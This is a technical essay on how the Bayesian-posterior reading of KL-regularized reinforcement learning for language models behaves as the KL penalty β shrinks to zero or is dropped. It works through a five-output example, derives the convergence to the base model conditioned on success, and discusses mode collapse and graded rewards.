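# What happens to the Bayesian reading of KL-regularized reinforcement learning as the penalty goes to zero

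## KL-regularized reinforcement learning read as a Bayesian update

KL-regularized reinforcement learning is a standard way of adjusting a language model after its initial training on text. The developer samples outputs from the model, scores each one, and changes the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A penalty, measured as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, keeps the model close to the starting model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed that the optimal result of this procedure has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the starting model as the prior and the scores as the evidence. The argument depends on the penalty, which many developers now make very small or leave out, so it is unclear how much of the Bayesian reading still applies.

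### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy. Here π₀ is the base model, the policy before reinforcement learning, and q is any policy that might replace it. The reward r(y) is a number that scores the output y. A binary reward is 1 if a checker accepts the output, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, and 0 otherwise. A graded reward can take many values and often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences between pairs of texts.

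The KL divergence measures how far q has moved from π₀:

KL(q‖π₀) = E_q[log(q(y)/π₀(y))]

Here E_q is the average over outputs drawn from q, and the divergence is in nats if the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. Because the average is over q's outputs, the divergence is large when q often produces outputs that are rare under π₀, but modest when q only stops producing outputs that are common under π₀.

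The penalized objective subtracts this divergence, with a weight β, from the expected reward:

J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β·KL(q‖π₀)

When β is large, a departure from the base model must increase the expected reward a lot to improve the objective. At β = 0, the objective is just the expected reward and no longer includes π₀.

For any β above zero, and any reward with an upper bound, exactly one policy maximizes J. It is the tilted distribution

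p_β(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z, the sum of π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes a few lines, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out for the case of language models. Start from the divergence between q and p_β, and replace log p_β(y) by log π₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z:

KL(q‖p_β) = E_q[log q(y) − log π₀(y)] − E_q[r(y)]/β + log Z

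The first term on the right is KL(q‖π₀). Together the first two terms are −J(q)/β, so

J(q) = β·[log Z − KL(q‖p_β)]

Z does not depend on q, so maximizing the objective means minimizing KL(q‖p_β), which reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals p_β.

The identity also applies when the policy is a neural network, which cannot represent every distribution. Among the policies the network can represent, the one with the highest J also has the smallest KL(q‖p_β), so maximizing penalized reward is the same task as approaching a fixed target distribution. The task separates by prompt, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) states in its proof, and each prompt has its own π₀, Z and optimum. The tilt only rescales the base model's probabilities, so an output with zero probability under the base model also has zero probability under p_β, however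 high its reward.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis, then renormalizes to give the posterior probability. The formula for p_β has the same form. Korbak and colleagues read π₀ as the prior over outputs, exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood, and p_β as the posterior.

The evidence is harder to identify, because nothing has been observed except a score. The usual approach, known as control as inference, is to imagine an event O, "this output is optimal", and assume that it occurs with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β) given an output y, where r_max is the highest reward. Subtracting r_max keeps the probability at or below 1 and cancels in normalization. Conditioning the base model on O then gives p_β. The log probability of O under the base model equals log Z up to a constant, and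 by the identity above, J(q)/β equals log Z − KL(q‖p_β). Statisticians call such a quantity an evidence lower bound. Training with a KL penalty adjusts q to raise this bound, so on this account it is variational inference, a common method for approximating a posterior that is too complicated to compute.

The exponential likelihood is a modelling choice. For a strict requirement, such as never producing a curse word, Korbak and colleagues suggest a likelihood that removes the offending outputs and leaves the rest in their original proportions. They argue that the main benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates choosing a target distribution from finding a way to sample from it. A model can fail because its developer chose a poor target or because training approximated a good target badly, and these failures have different remedies.

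*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies this separation to models that outsiders can query but not retrain. To get the effect of reinforcement learning, it takes the fixed model as the prior and samples from the posterior directly. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel, uses a small learned network to estimate how much reward each will collect, and at intervals discards weak attempts and copies strong ones. In three simulated environments (online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game), it beat prompting, and with enough computation at test time it also beat models trained with GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. The posterior is therefore a workable target even without reinforcement learning, though the scores measure task success and give little evidence of how closely the samples match p_β.

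Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian account does not explain why, in earlier experiments, expected reward grew during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. They also acknowledge that it gives little guidance on choosing hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes by hand, such as β.

### β as the strength of the evidence

What β does to the update is easy to state, since

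exp(r/β) = (exp(r))^(1/β)

Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of independent observations, so raising a likelihood to the power 1/β has the same effect as repeating the observation 1/β times. The reward counts once at β = 1 and 50 times at β = 0.02. If the checker has given only one verdict, the posterior at β = 0.02 is far more confident than that verdict warrants, unless exp(r) badly understated the checker's reliability.

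The count depends on the units of the reward. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026), which applies statistical physics to this kind of training, defines β as the penalty coefficient divided by the scale of the reward, because only that ratio affects the optimum. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty. "Fifty times" means counting evidence fifty times, where that evidence supports a correct output e ≈ 2.72 times as well as an incorrect one.

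The same paper considers training in rounds, where each round uses the previous optimum as its reference policy and keeps the penalty at β₀. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r(y)/β₀) and renormalizes, so after m rounds the policy is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(m·r(y)/β₀). A single round with penalty β₀/m would produce the same policy. Repeatedly resetting the reference model therefore weakens the penalty relative to the original base model, even if β₀ stays the same.

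A small example from Dymetman, used throughout, illustrates the effect. Suppose a prompt has only five possible outputs, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25 under the base model. The first three are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the other two receive 0. The base success rate, A, is the total probability of the correct outputs, here 0.5.

| Output | Reward | Base model | p_β at β = 1 | p_β at β = 0.455 |
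|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.322 | 0.396 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.263 | 0.324 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.050 |

With a binary reward, the update follows Bayes' rule for odds. The odds of a correct answer under p_β are the odds under the base model, A/(1 − A), multiplied by exp(1/β). Here the base odds are 1 to 1, so reaching a 90 percent success rate, or odds of 9 to 1, requires a factor of 9 and a β of about 0.45. For a weaker base model with A = 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9, so reaching the same success rate requires a factor of 81 and a β of about 0.23. Dymetman concludes that β is a poor basis for comparing experiments, and that developers should instead choose the success rate they want and calculate β from it.

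At β = 0.02 the factor is e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹. Even if the base model answered a prompt correctly only once in a billion attempts, the target distribution would put almost all its probability on correct answers. In the example, the two wrong outputs would have almost no probability, while the three correct ones would stay in the ratio 10 to 22 to 18.

### How large β is in practice

In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his RLHF Book, Lambert says that the first paper to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models set a target for the KL divergence and used a feedback controller to stay near it, raising or lowering β by at most 2 percent per update. In the Bayesian reading, the developer chose how far the posterior should be from the prior, and the controller adjusted the strength of the evidence to match. Lambert describes current practice as a small constant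 β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, no KL term. The open-source library open-instruct, for instance, uses a constant of 0.05.

GRPO's original default for β was 0.04. The algorithm samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. For rewards of 0 and 1, that standard deviation is at most about one half, so dividing by it at least doubles the scale of the reward. A β of 0.04 is therefore equivalent to 0.02 or less relative to the raw reward, and the exact value depends on the difficulty of the prompt.

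Some developers use a much smaller β. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared the old default of 0.04 with 0.001 and found the smaller value better on three of four measures, by 0.7 to 2.4 points, and slightly worse on the fourth. For about 200 steps of the run at 0.04, the model also wrote long and often nonsensical answers. For a binary reward, the optimal policies at the two values are nearly identical on any prompt that the base model solves at least once in a million tries, so most of the difference between such runs presumably comes from the path that training takes and not from the optimum.

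Two papers from March 2025 helped make β = 0 an accepted choice. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the KL term on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its initial distribution anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue instead that the penalty is useful with a learned reward model because it keeps the policy near the texts the reward model was trained on, the only region where that model is accurate. A rule-based checker's accuracy isn't limited in this way, so they set β to zero throughout and save the memory and computation the reference model would need. Other recipes later dropped the penalty too, including *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs.

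Not every recipe drops the penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily broke down without it and that a β as small as 0.0001 was enough to prevent this, though the paper allows that its type of problem may be unusual. Recent large recipes mostly omit the penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5, whose developers removed it to speed up learning, and Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3. He also lists *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored and which trained models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. According to Lambert, the team found that a small penalty made training breakdowns less severe but also lowered the reward, and settled on β = 0.

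These developers were not thinking about posteriors, but their reasons bear on the Bayesian reading. The argument of Liu and colleagues fits that reading well, because a checker that is right everywhere provides strong evidence, and strong evidence justifies a large 1/β. The argument in *DAPO* fits less well. A posterior can be far from its prior, but the prior still determines how probability is split among outputs that the evidence supports equally, such as the three correct answers in the example. At β = 0, the formula for p_β divides by zero, and nothing in the objective determines that split any more.

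### Four views of the limit

What remains of the Bayesian reading when β shrinks to zero or the developer drops the penalty? Can stopping after finitely many steps, or clipping the updates (limiting how far each one can usefully push a probability), preserve any of it?

One view is that, as β shrinks, the optimal policy approaches the base model conditioned on the best outputs, so the Bayesian reading survives as a limiting case. A second view concerns β = 0 itself, where all policies that produce only top-reward outputs score the same and the base model no longer determines the optimum. Korbak and colleagues warned of collapse onto a few outputs in this setting. The third and fourth views concern the training process rather than the objective. The third is that a model learning from its own samples still tends to settle on solutions near the base model. The fourth is that ordinary gradient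 steps favour outputs that were already likely, so training doesn't keep the proportions that conditioning would preserve.

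## First view: as β shrinks, the target becomes the base model conditioned on the best outputs

On the first view, a weaker penalty means stronger evidence, and as β goes to zero the posterior becomes the base model conditioned on success. Conditioning is the simplest kind of Bayesian update: discard every possibility that contradicts the evidence, then rescale the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a binary reward this gives the conditional distribution

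p*(y) = π₀(y)/A if the checker accepts y, and 0 otherwise

In the five-output example, A is 0.5, so conditioning removes the two incorrect outputs and doubles the probabilities of the three correct ones, from 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proved that p_β approaches p* as β goes to zero, and proposed p* as the ideal target for training against a checker. Dymetman, a co-author, later extended the proof to a stricter measure of closeness. Both proofs assume that A lies strictly between 0 and 1.

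### The limit for a binary reward

With a binary reward, exp(r(y)/β) has only two values: e^(1/β) for accepted outputs and 1 for all others. The normalizing constant is therefore

Z = A·e^(1/β) + (1 − A)

Dividing the numerator and denominator of p_β by e^(1/β) gives

p_β(y) = π₀(y) / (A + (1 − A)·e^(−1/β)) if the checker accepts y

p_β(y) = π₀(y)·e^(−1/β) / (A + (1 − A)·e^(−1/β)) if it rejects y

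As β shrinks, e^(−1/β) goes to zero, so the first expression tends to π₀(y)/A and the second to zero. Each output's probability therefore converges to its probability under p*.

A language model has a vast number of possible outputs, so it is useful to bound the total error as well. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. Between p* and p_β, it equals the probability that p_β still gives to rejected outputs:

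TV(p*, p_β) = (1 − A)·e^(−1/β) / (A + (1 − A)·e^(−1/β))

This also goes to zero. Dymetman's addition concerns the KL divergence from p* to p_β. The ratio p*(y)/p_β(y) is the same for every accepted output, so the average in the divergence reduces to a single term:

KL(p*‖p_β) = log(1 + ((1 − A)/A)·e^(−1/β))

The divergence KL(p*‖p_β) also goes to zero as β shrinks. This is a stricter test because the divergence would be large if p_β gave very little probability to outputs that p* often produces. The divergence in the other direction, KL(p_β‖p*), is infinite at every positive β because p_β always gives some probability to incorrect outputs, while p* gives them none.

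Both measures depend only on the success rate. If μ is the probability that an output drawn from p_β is correct, the total variation distance is 1 − μ and KL(p*‖p_β) is −log μ. In the five-output example, the values are:

| β | Success rate μ | Distance to the limit, KL(p*‖p_β) | Distance from the base model, KL(p_β‖π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.111 |
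| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.328 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.693 |

At β = 0.2, the five outputs have probabilities of 0.199, 0.437, 0.358, 0.003 and 0.003, already close to their limits of 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0.

Convergence is fast because halving β squares the factor e^(−1/β). At β = 0.02, the total variation distance is below 10^(−12) even for a prompt that the base model answers correctly once in a billion attempts.

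How small β must be for the target to favor correct answers still depends on the prompt. The target's success rate reaches one half when the base model's odds of a correct answer, A/(1 − A), equal e^(−1/β). That corresponds to a base success rate of 27 percent at β = 1 and about one in 22,000 at β = 0.1. For prompts with a much lower base success rate, the target still consists mostly of incorrect answers. If A is zero, every output the base model can produce has the same reward, so p_β equals π₀ at every β.

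### From uncertain to certain evidence

The formulas above also show that p_β is a mixture of two fixed distributions:

p_β = μ·p* + (1 − μ)·π₀(· | rejected)

Here π₀(· | rejected) is the base model restricted to incorrect outputs and renormalized. Only the weight μ depends on β. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed an update of this form for evidence that leaves a proposition uncertain. His rule changes the probability that the proposition is true but keeps the relative probabilities within the true cases and within the false ones. When the proposition becomes certain, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

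The larger the factor e^(1/β), the less doubt remains. It rises from 2.7 at β = 1 to 148 at β = 0.2, and grows without bound as β goes to zero. In the limit, the evidence is certain and every rejected output has probability zero.

The relative odds of the correct outputs stay the same throughout. For any two outputs y and y′,

p_β(y)/p_β(y′) = (π₀(y)/π₀(y′))·exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β)

If two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so their probability ratio doesn't depend on β. In the example, output 2 is 2.2 times as likely as output 1 under the base model, and it stays 2.2 times as likely at every β and in the limit. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a defect, because lowering β never helps a rare correct answer catch up with a common one. As Bayesian inference it is the right result, because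 the only evidence is that an output is correct, and that evidence doesn't favour one correct output over another.

The same distribution can arise without a small β. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) sets the reward to the log probability that an output would receive positive feedback, and the KL weight to 1. The optimal policy is then the base model's posterior given positive feedback. If correct outputs always receive positive feedback and incorrect ones never do, the reward is 0 for correct outputs and minus infinity for incorrect ones, and the posterior is p*. Lowering β with rewards of 1 and 0 has a similar effect, because the optimum depends on r and β only through r/β. The gap in r/β between correct and incorrect outputs is 1/β, which grows as β shrinks.

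Repeated training with a moderate penalty also approaches p*, provided that each round reaches its optimum. β stays fixed, but resetting the reference model to the latest policy after each round weakens the penalty relative to the original base model. Once the policy equals p*, further rounds have no effect, because all its outputs already have a reward of 1.

Counting one verdict many times does no harm if the checker is always right, because a single verdict would already justify certainty. If the checker sometimes makes mistakes, the limit still treats every verdict as certain, so it excludes correct answers that the checker rejects and keeps incorrect answers that the checker accepts. Therefore, p* is the base model conditioned on acceptance, which is the same as correctness only if the checker is reliable.

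### The closest policy that is always correct

Many policies produce only correct outputs. In the example, a policy could always produce output 1, or choose evenly among the first three. Of all these policies, p* is the closest to the base model, measured by KL(q‖π₀), the divergence in the training penalty.

Dymetman's proof is short. If q produces only accepted outputs, then π₀(y) = A·p*(y) for every output it produces, so

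KL(q‖π₀) = E_q[log(q(y)/(A·p*(y)))] = KL(q‖p*) − log A

The term −log A is the same for every such q, and KL(q‖p*) is zero only when q equals p*. So p* is the only such q that minimizes the divergence from the base model, and the minimum is −log A.

In the example, −log A is log 2, or 0.693 nats. The other policies that are always correct cost more:

| Policy | KL divergence from the base model |
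|---|---|
| p* | 0.693 |
| Outputs 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability | 0.745 |
| Always output 2 | 1.514 |
| Always output 1 | 2.303 |

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) independently proved the same result in *RL's Razor*, while studying why some kinds of fine-tuning make models forget earlier skills. They describe p* as the result of rejection sampling, which draws outputs from the base model and keeps only those the checker accepts. Anyone with the base model and the checker can therefore sample from p* exactly, without training, by drawing until the checker accepts an output. This takes 1/A draws on average, which is practical when A is 0.1 but not when A is one in a billion.

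The divergence −log A is the logarithm of that average number of draws, so it grows slowly as prompts get harder. It is 2.3 nats for a prompt that the base model answers correctly one time in ten, 13.8 at one in a million and 20.7 at one in a billion. However small β becomes, the optimal policy's divergence from the base model never exceeds −log A, because stronger evidence can do no more than rule out the incorrect outputs.

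Because the divergence stays finite, the penalty β·KL(p_β‖π₀) goes to zero along with β. It still distinguishes between policies that are always correct. For any such policy q,

J(q) = 1 + β·log A − β·KL(q‖p*)

The policy that always produces output 1 has KL(q‖p*) = 1.609, so its objective is lower than that of p* by 1.609β. The gap is 0.16 at β = 0.1 and 0.0016 at β = 0.001. p* has the higher objective for every β > 0, and the two policies are equal only at β = 0.

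Whether p* scores higher on the objective than a policy that is sometimes wrong depends on β, because such a policy can stay closer to the base model. One such policy is correct 99 percent of the time and keeps the base model's proportions among correct and among incorrect outputs. In the example, its divergence from the base model is 0.637 nats, 0.056 less than that of p*, and its expected reward is 0.01 lower. p* therefore scores higher when 0.056β is less than 0.01, which means when β is below about 0.18.

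Dymetman shows more generally that the objective favours p* over any other fixed policy once β is small enough, where the threshold depends on that policy. This is consistent with p_β being the best policy at its own β, because p_β moves closer to p* as β shrinks.

### Linking β, success rate and KL cost

For a binary reward, three formulas connect β with the success rate and the divergence from the base model:

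μ = A·e^(1/β) / (A·e^(1/β) + 1 − A)

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A)

KL(p_β‖π₀) = μ·log(μ/A) + (1 − μ)·log((1 − μ)/(1 − A))

The third formula is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability μ and the other with probability A. It depends only on these two probabilities because p_β keeps the base model's proportions among correct outputs and among incorrect outputs. For a given A, β determines both the success rate and the KL divergence. Among policies with the same success rate, p_β has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, so any policy with a higher success rate must have a larger divergence than p_β.

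The second formula solves the odds rule from the previous section for β. It sets 1/β to the log odds of success that the developer wants plus the log odds against success under the base model. If the developer wants 90 percent success and A is already 0.9, the two terms cancel, so 1/β is zero and the target is the base model.

The table compares three base success rates. Its last column shows the result of using the same β for all of them.

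| Base success rate A | β for 90% success | KL cost at 90% success | KL cost in the limit, −log A | Success rate at β = 0.455 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 3.82 | 4.61 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 1.76 | 2.30 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 90% |

A training set usually mixes easy and hard prompts, so the same differences occur within a single run. At a moderate β, the target can put nearly all its probability on correct outputs for one prompt and most of it on wrong outputs for another.

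Dymetman proposes choosing a success rate and calculating β from it. This requires an estimate of A, which a developer can get by running the checker on a batch of the base model's outputs. That is easy when A is 0.1, but when A is 0.001 even a rough estimate takes several thousand samples. When β is very small, the success rate is close to 1 on every prompt that the base model has a realistic chance of solving, so the exact value of A matters less for it. A still matters for the KL divergence from the base model, which is close to −log A and so varies from prompt to prompt.

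The formulas also show how the evidence can become infinitely strong while the total KL divergence stays finite. The extra KL divergence per unit of success rate is 1/β, which grows without limit as β shrinks, but the remaining gap to full success shrinks much faster. At β = 0.2, one more percentage point of success adds roughly 0.05 nats. With A = 0.5, going from 99 to 100 percent adds only 0.056 nats.

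### Any reward with an attained maximum

The result does not depend on the reward being binary. Suppose the highest reward is M and at least one output earns it. Let B be the set of outputs that do, and π₀(B) their total probability under the base model. Dymetman shows that, as β goes to zero, p_β tends to the base model conditioned on B, KL(p*‖p_β) goes to zero, and the KL cost tends to −log π₀(B). The reason is easiest to see with the tilted distribution written in terms of each output's shortfall from the maximum:

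p_β(y) is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(−(M − r(y))/β)

For outputs in B, the exponential is 1 at every β, so they keep their proportions from the base model. For every other output, it goes to zero as β shrinks. The speed depends on the gap between the best reward and the next best. A gap of 0.1 requires a β ten times smaller than a gap of 1 for the same suppression. With a graded reward, B may contain only one output, which then gets all the probability in the limit.

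The requirement that some output reaches the maximum reward is easy to meet for language models. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum output length has finitely many possible outputs, so at least one must have the highest reward. Without a length limit, rewards could approach a bound that no output reaches. Probability would then keep moving to better outputs as β shrank, and p_β would have no limiting distribution.

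These results treat the whole output as a single choice, which suits a model that answers a prompt and stops. The theory is less complete for policies that take many actions in an environment. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that as the penalty weight goes to zero, the values of the optimal policies converge to a limit that depends on the reference policy and can differ from the true optimum. It is unclear whether the policies themselves converge. To construct methods that do converge, the paper assumes that the reference policy puts enough probability near the best actions to keep the KL divergence bounded. The corresponding condition for a single output is π₀(B) > 0, which keeps −log π₀(B) finite.

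## Second view: at β = 0 the base model no longer determines the answer

A developer who drops the penalty isn't taking a limit but maximizing a different objective:

J₀(q) = E_q[r(y)]

On the second view, the Bayesian reading no longer applies at β = 0, because a posterior needs a prior and nothing in J₀ serves as one. The convergence of p_β to p* concerns objectives with a positive β, and a developer who sets β to zero is not optimizing any of them.

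### A flat objective

With a binary reward, J₀(q) is the success rate, so every policy that produces only correct outputs has the maximum value of 1. In the five-output example, these are the policies that divide all the probability among outputs 1, 2 and 3. They form a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always produces one of the three outputs. The conditional distribution p*, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, is one point inside the triangle. Dymetman describes the objective as completely flat over this set, meaning that moving probability from output 2 to output 1 does not change it.

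At β = 0, the prior no longer affects which policies are optimal. If the base model had given the three correct outputs probabilities of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05, p* would change to 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, but the triangle of optimal policies at β = 0 would stay the same.

For other rewards, which policies are optimal depends on how many outputs reach the maximum reward. If only one does, the unique optimum is to always produce it. If several tie, infinitely many policies are optimal, as in the binary case. If rewards approach a bound that no output reaches, no policy is optimal. The base model's probabilities do not affect the result in any of these cases.

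### The order of limits

In the first view, we find the best policy for each positive β and then let β go to zero, which gives p*. In the second, we set β to zero first, and every policy in the triangle is then optimal. The results are compatible because p* lies in the triangle, but the second calculation gives no reason to choose it.

Dymetman explains that the information is lost when we set β to zero before comparing the policies. For every positive β, p* beats the policy that always produces output 1 by 1.609β, so p* keeps its higher rank as β shrinks toward zero. At β = 0 itself, the two policies tie.

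Measured by KL divergence from the target p_β, the difference does not shrink with β, and always producing output 1 is 1.609 nats worse than p* at every positive β. But training follows the objective, whose gradient is −β times the gradient of KL(q‖p_β). Among policies that are always correct, the pull toward p* is therefore proportional to β. With a fixed step size, moving a given distance toward p* takes roughly a thousand times as many steps at β = 0.001 as at β = 1.

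The limit also depends on which penalty goes to zero. Some developers add an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading out its probability. An appendix to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* derives the optimum when the KL penalty has weight β and the entropy bonus has weight η:

q(y) is proportional to π₀(y)^(β/(β+η))·exp(r(y)/(β+η))

The same paper gives the optimum for a KL penalty in the opposite direction, KL(π₀‖q). This optimum also keeps the base model's proportions among outputs with equal rewards. In the example, these formulas have the following limits.

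| Term that goes to zero | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, in either direction | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| KL penalty and entropy bonus, equal weights | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Entropy bonus alone | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

All of these routes end at the same objective, J₀, so J₀ cannot determine which row is right. The KL penalty selects p*. This does not count against the first view if a developer keeps a small positive β, because the objective then includes the penalty. If a developer trains at β = 0, any claim that the result should resemble p* must rest on something other than the objective, such as training starting from the base model.

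### Collapse under pure reward maximization

Korbak and colleagues went further and argued that maximizing reward alone makes a language model's distribution collapse. Moving probability from a lower-scoring text to a higher-scoring one always raises the expected reward, so the optimum puts everything on the best text. Better exploration would not help, since the optimum would be the same even if training sampled uniformly from all possible texts. Nor would a perfect reward, since a model that only ever writes the single best text has still lost the rest of its distribution. (Whether that is a loss is disputed.)

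This argument works when one text scores highest. For ties, Korbak and colleagues say only that the probability would go to the tied texts, which is also true of p*. When several correct answers tie at β = 0, a policy that collapses onto one of them scores the same as a policy that spreads its probability over all of them.

Experiments nevertheless found collapse when many texts tied for the highest reward. In 2021, Khalifa and colleagues gave a language model a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text. Repeating the word earned nothing extra, but the trained model still had very low entropy and repeated "Paris" as often as possible. The base model conditioned on the word would have earned full reward while writing much more ordinary text, so the objective can't explain the repetition. A plausible cause is that a neural network uses the same parameters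 at every position in a text, so an update that makes the word more likely in one place tends to make it more likely elsewhere.

Korbak and colleagues also note that maximizing reward without a KL term had degraded models in translation, summarization, dialogue and other tasks, whereas methods that minimize divergence from a target distribution worked well even when they were not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that KL-regularized training succeeds because it minimizes a divergence, not because it maximizes reward. The first finding no longer holds in general, because recipes such as *DAPO* now train capable reasoning models with no KL term. But the capability of these models doesn't show that their outputs are still as varied as those of their base models.

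*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the objective, and rejects the common explanation that exploration or regularization is too weak. It argues that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure toward collapse, and needs careful tuning to do so. Its alternative divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that training leads to probabilities proportional to reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, all correct outcomes become equally probable, which is not conditioning either. The paper derives the collapse from idealized learning dynamics. Among outputs with equal rewards, J₀ is the same for a varied policy and a collapsed one, so any narrowing must come from the updates.

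### Graded rewards

With a graded reward, exact ties at the top may be rare. If a single output scores highest, its probability goes to 1 as β goes to 0. This limit is still the base model conditioned on the set of top-scoring outputs, but that set has only one member, so none of the base model's spread remains. Any two base models have the same limit if both give the best output some probability.

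A small change to the example is enough. Suppose output 1 earns 1.1 instead of 1, and the other rewards stay the same.

| β | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Outputs 4 and 5 together | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 31.7% | 25.9% | 26.5% | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 40.5% | 32.7% | 26.8% | 0.003% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 97.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% | below 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.14 |
| 0.01 | 99.98% | 0.01% | 0.01% | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 2.30 |
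| Limit | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.303 |

At β = 0.1, the incorrect outputs have almost no probability, while the three best outputs still share the rest. Output 1 gets nearly all the probability only when β falls well below the reward gap of 0.1. So a graded reward has no single threshold below which β is "small". As β shrinks, the target first moves nearly all probability away from outputs that are much worse than the best, and later from those that are only slightly worse.

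The later exclusions are hard to defend as inference if the reward is a learned estimate of human preferences. Developers usually fit a reward model so that a gap of d between two texts' scores corresponds to odds of e^d that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. A gap of 0.1 means odds of about 1.1 to 1, or a 52.5 percent chance. The update changes the relative odds of the two texts by the same factor of 1.1 at β = 1, but by a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.01. The human judgments behind these scores are also noisy. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates between annotators of 68 and 72 percent in two early projects. In the limit, even a tiny difference between two scores counts as certain evidence, although it may be an error of the reward model.

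The KL divergence from the base model also rises, in the example from 0.693 to 2.303 nats, because a policy that always produces the single best output y has a divergence of −log π₀(y). For long texts this can be hundreds of nats, since even a typical text is very improbable as an exact sequence of words. If a text has 500 tokens and the base model gives each a probability of 0.6, the divergence is about 255 nats. Conditioning on correctness usually gives a much smaller divergence, because many correct texts share the probability.

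*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, if the reference policy gives every action some probability, so does the optimum at any positive penalty weight. The paper presents this as a proof that KL regularization prevents collapse, which appears to contradict the argument above, but a positive probability can be too small to matter. At β = 0.01 in the table, outputs 2 and 3 together would appear about once in 5,500 samples, and at β = 0.001 they would in practice never appear.

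### Continuous outputs

The best text normally has a nonzero base probability, but in continuous settings such as robot control, the best action can have a base probability of exactly zero. In a simple example from *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, an agent chooses a number between 0 and 1. The reference policy, which serves as the base model, chooses uniformly. The reward is 1 for choosing exactly one half and 0 otherwise.

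Because the reference policy has zero probability of choosing exactly one half, the tilt changes nothing. The optimal policy is uniform at every positive β, so its expected reward stays at 0 as β goes to zero. At β = 0, the optimal policy always chooses one half and gets a reward of 1. The reward in the limit therefore differs from the reward at β = 0, whereas with tied text outputs only the policies can differ.

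The paper therefore defines a weaker standard, calling a policy "reference-optimal" if it does at least as well as the best that can be achieved with actions the reference policy has a positive chance of taking. The values of the penalized optima approach this standard as the penalty goes to zero. The paper treats it as a realistic ceiling, because neural policies that sample from a continuous distribution also have zero probability of choosing an isolated best action.

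For problems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that the penalized optimal policy converges to the optimal policy closest to the reference as the penalty goes to zero, if some optimal policy has a finite KL penalty. The proof does not extend to continuous problems. Under the paper's assumptions, the error in the values shrinks at least in proportion to the penalty weight, but the formula for the policy divides those values by the same weight, so the policy's error may not shrink.

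Its solution is to calculate the values with one penalty weight and choose actions with a larger one. Both weights go to zero, but the first goes faster. When the reference policy can reach the true optimum, the resulting policy converges to the reference policy restricted to the best actions in each state. Even in a finite problem, this limit can differ from the ordinary one. In a test with three states and two actions, the ordinary method settled on one of two equally good actions in one state, while the modified method chose evenly between them. When a task involves several decisions, "the reference policy conditioned on the best actions" can therefore refer to more than one policy.

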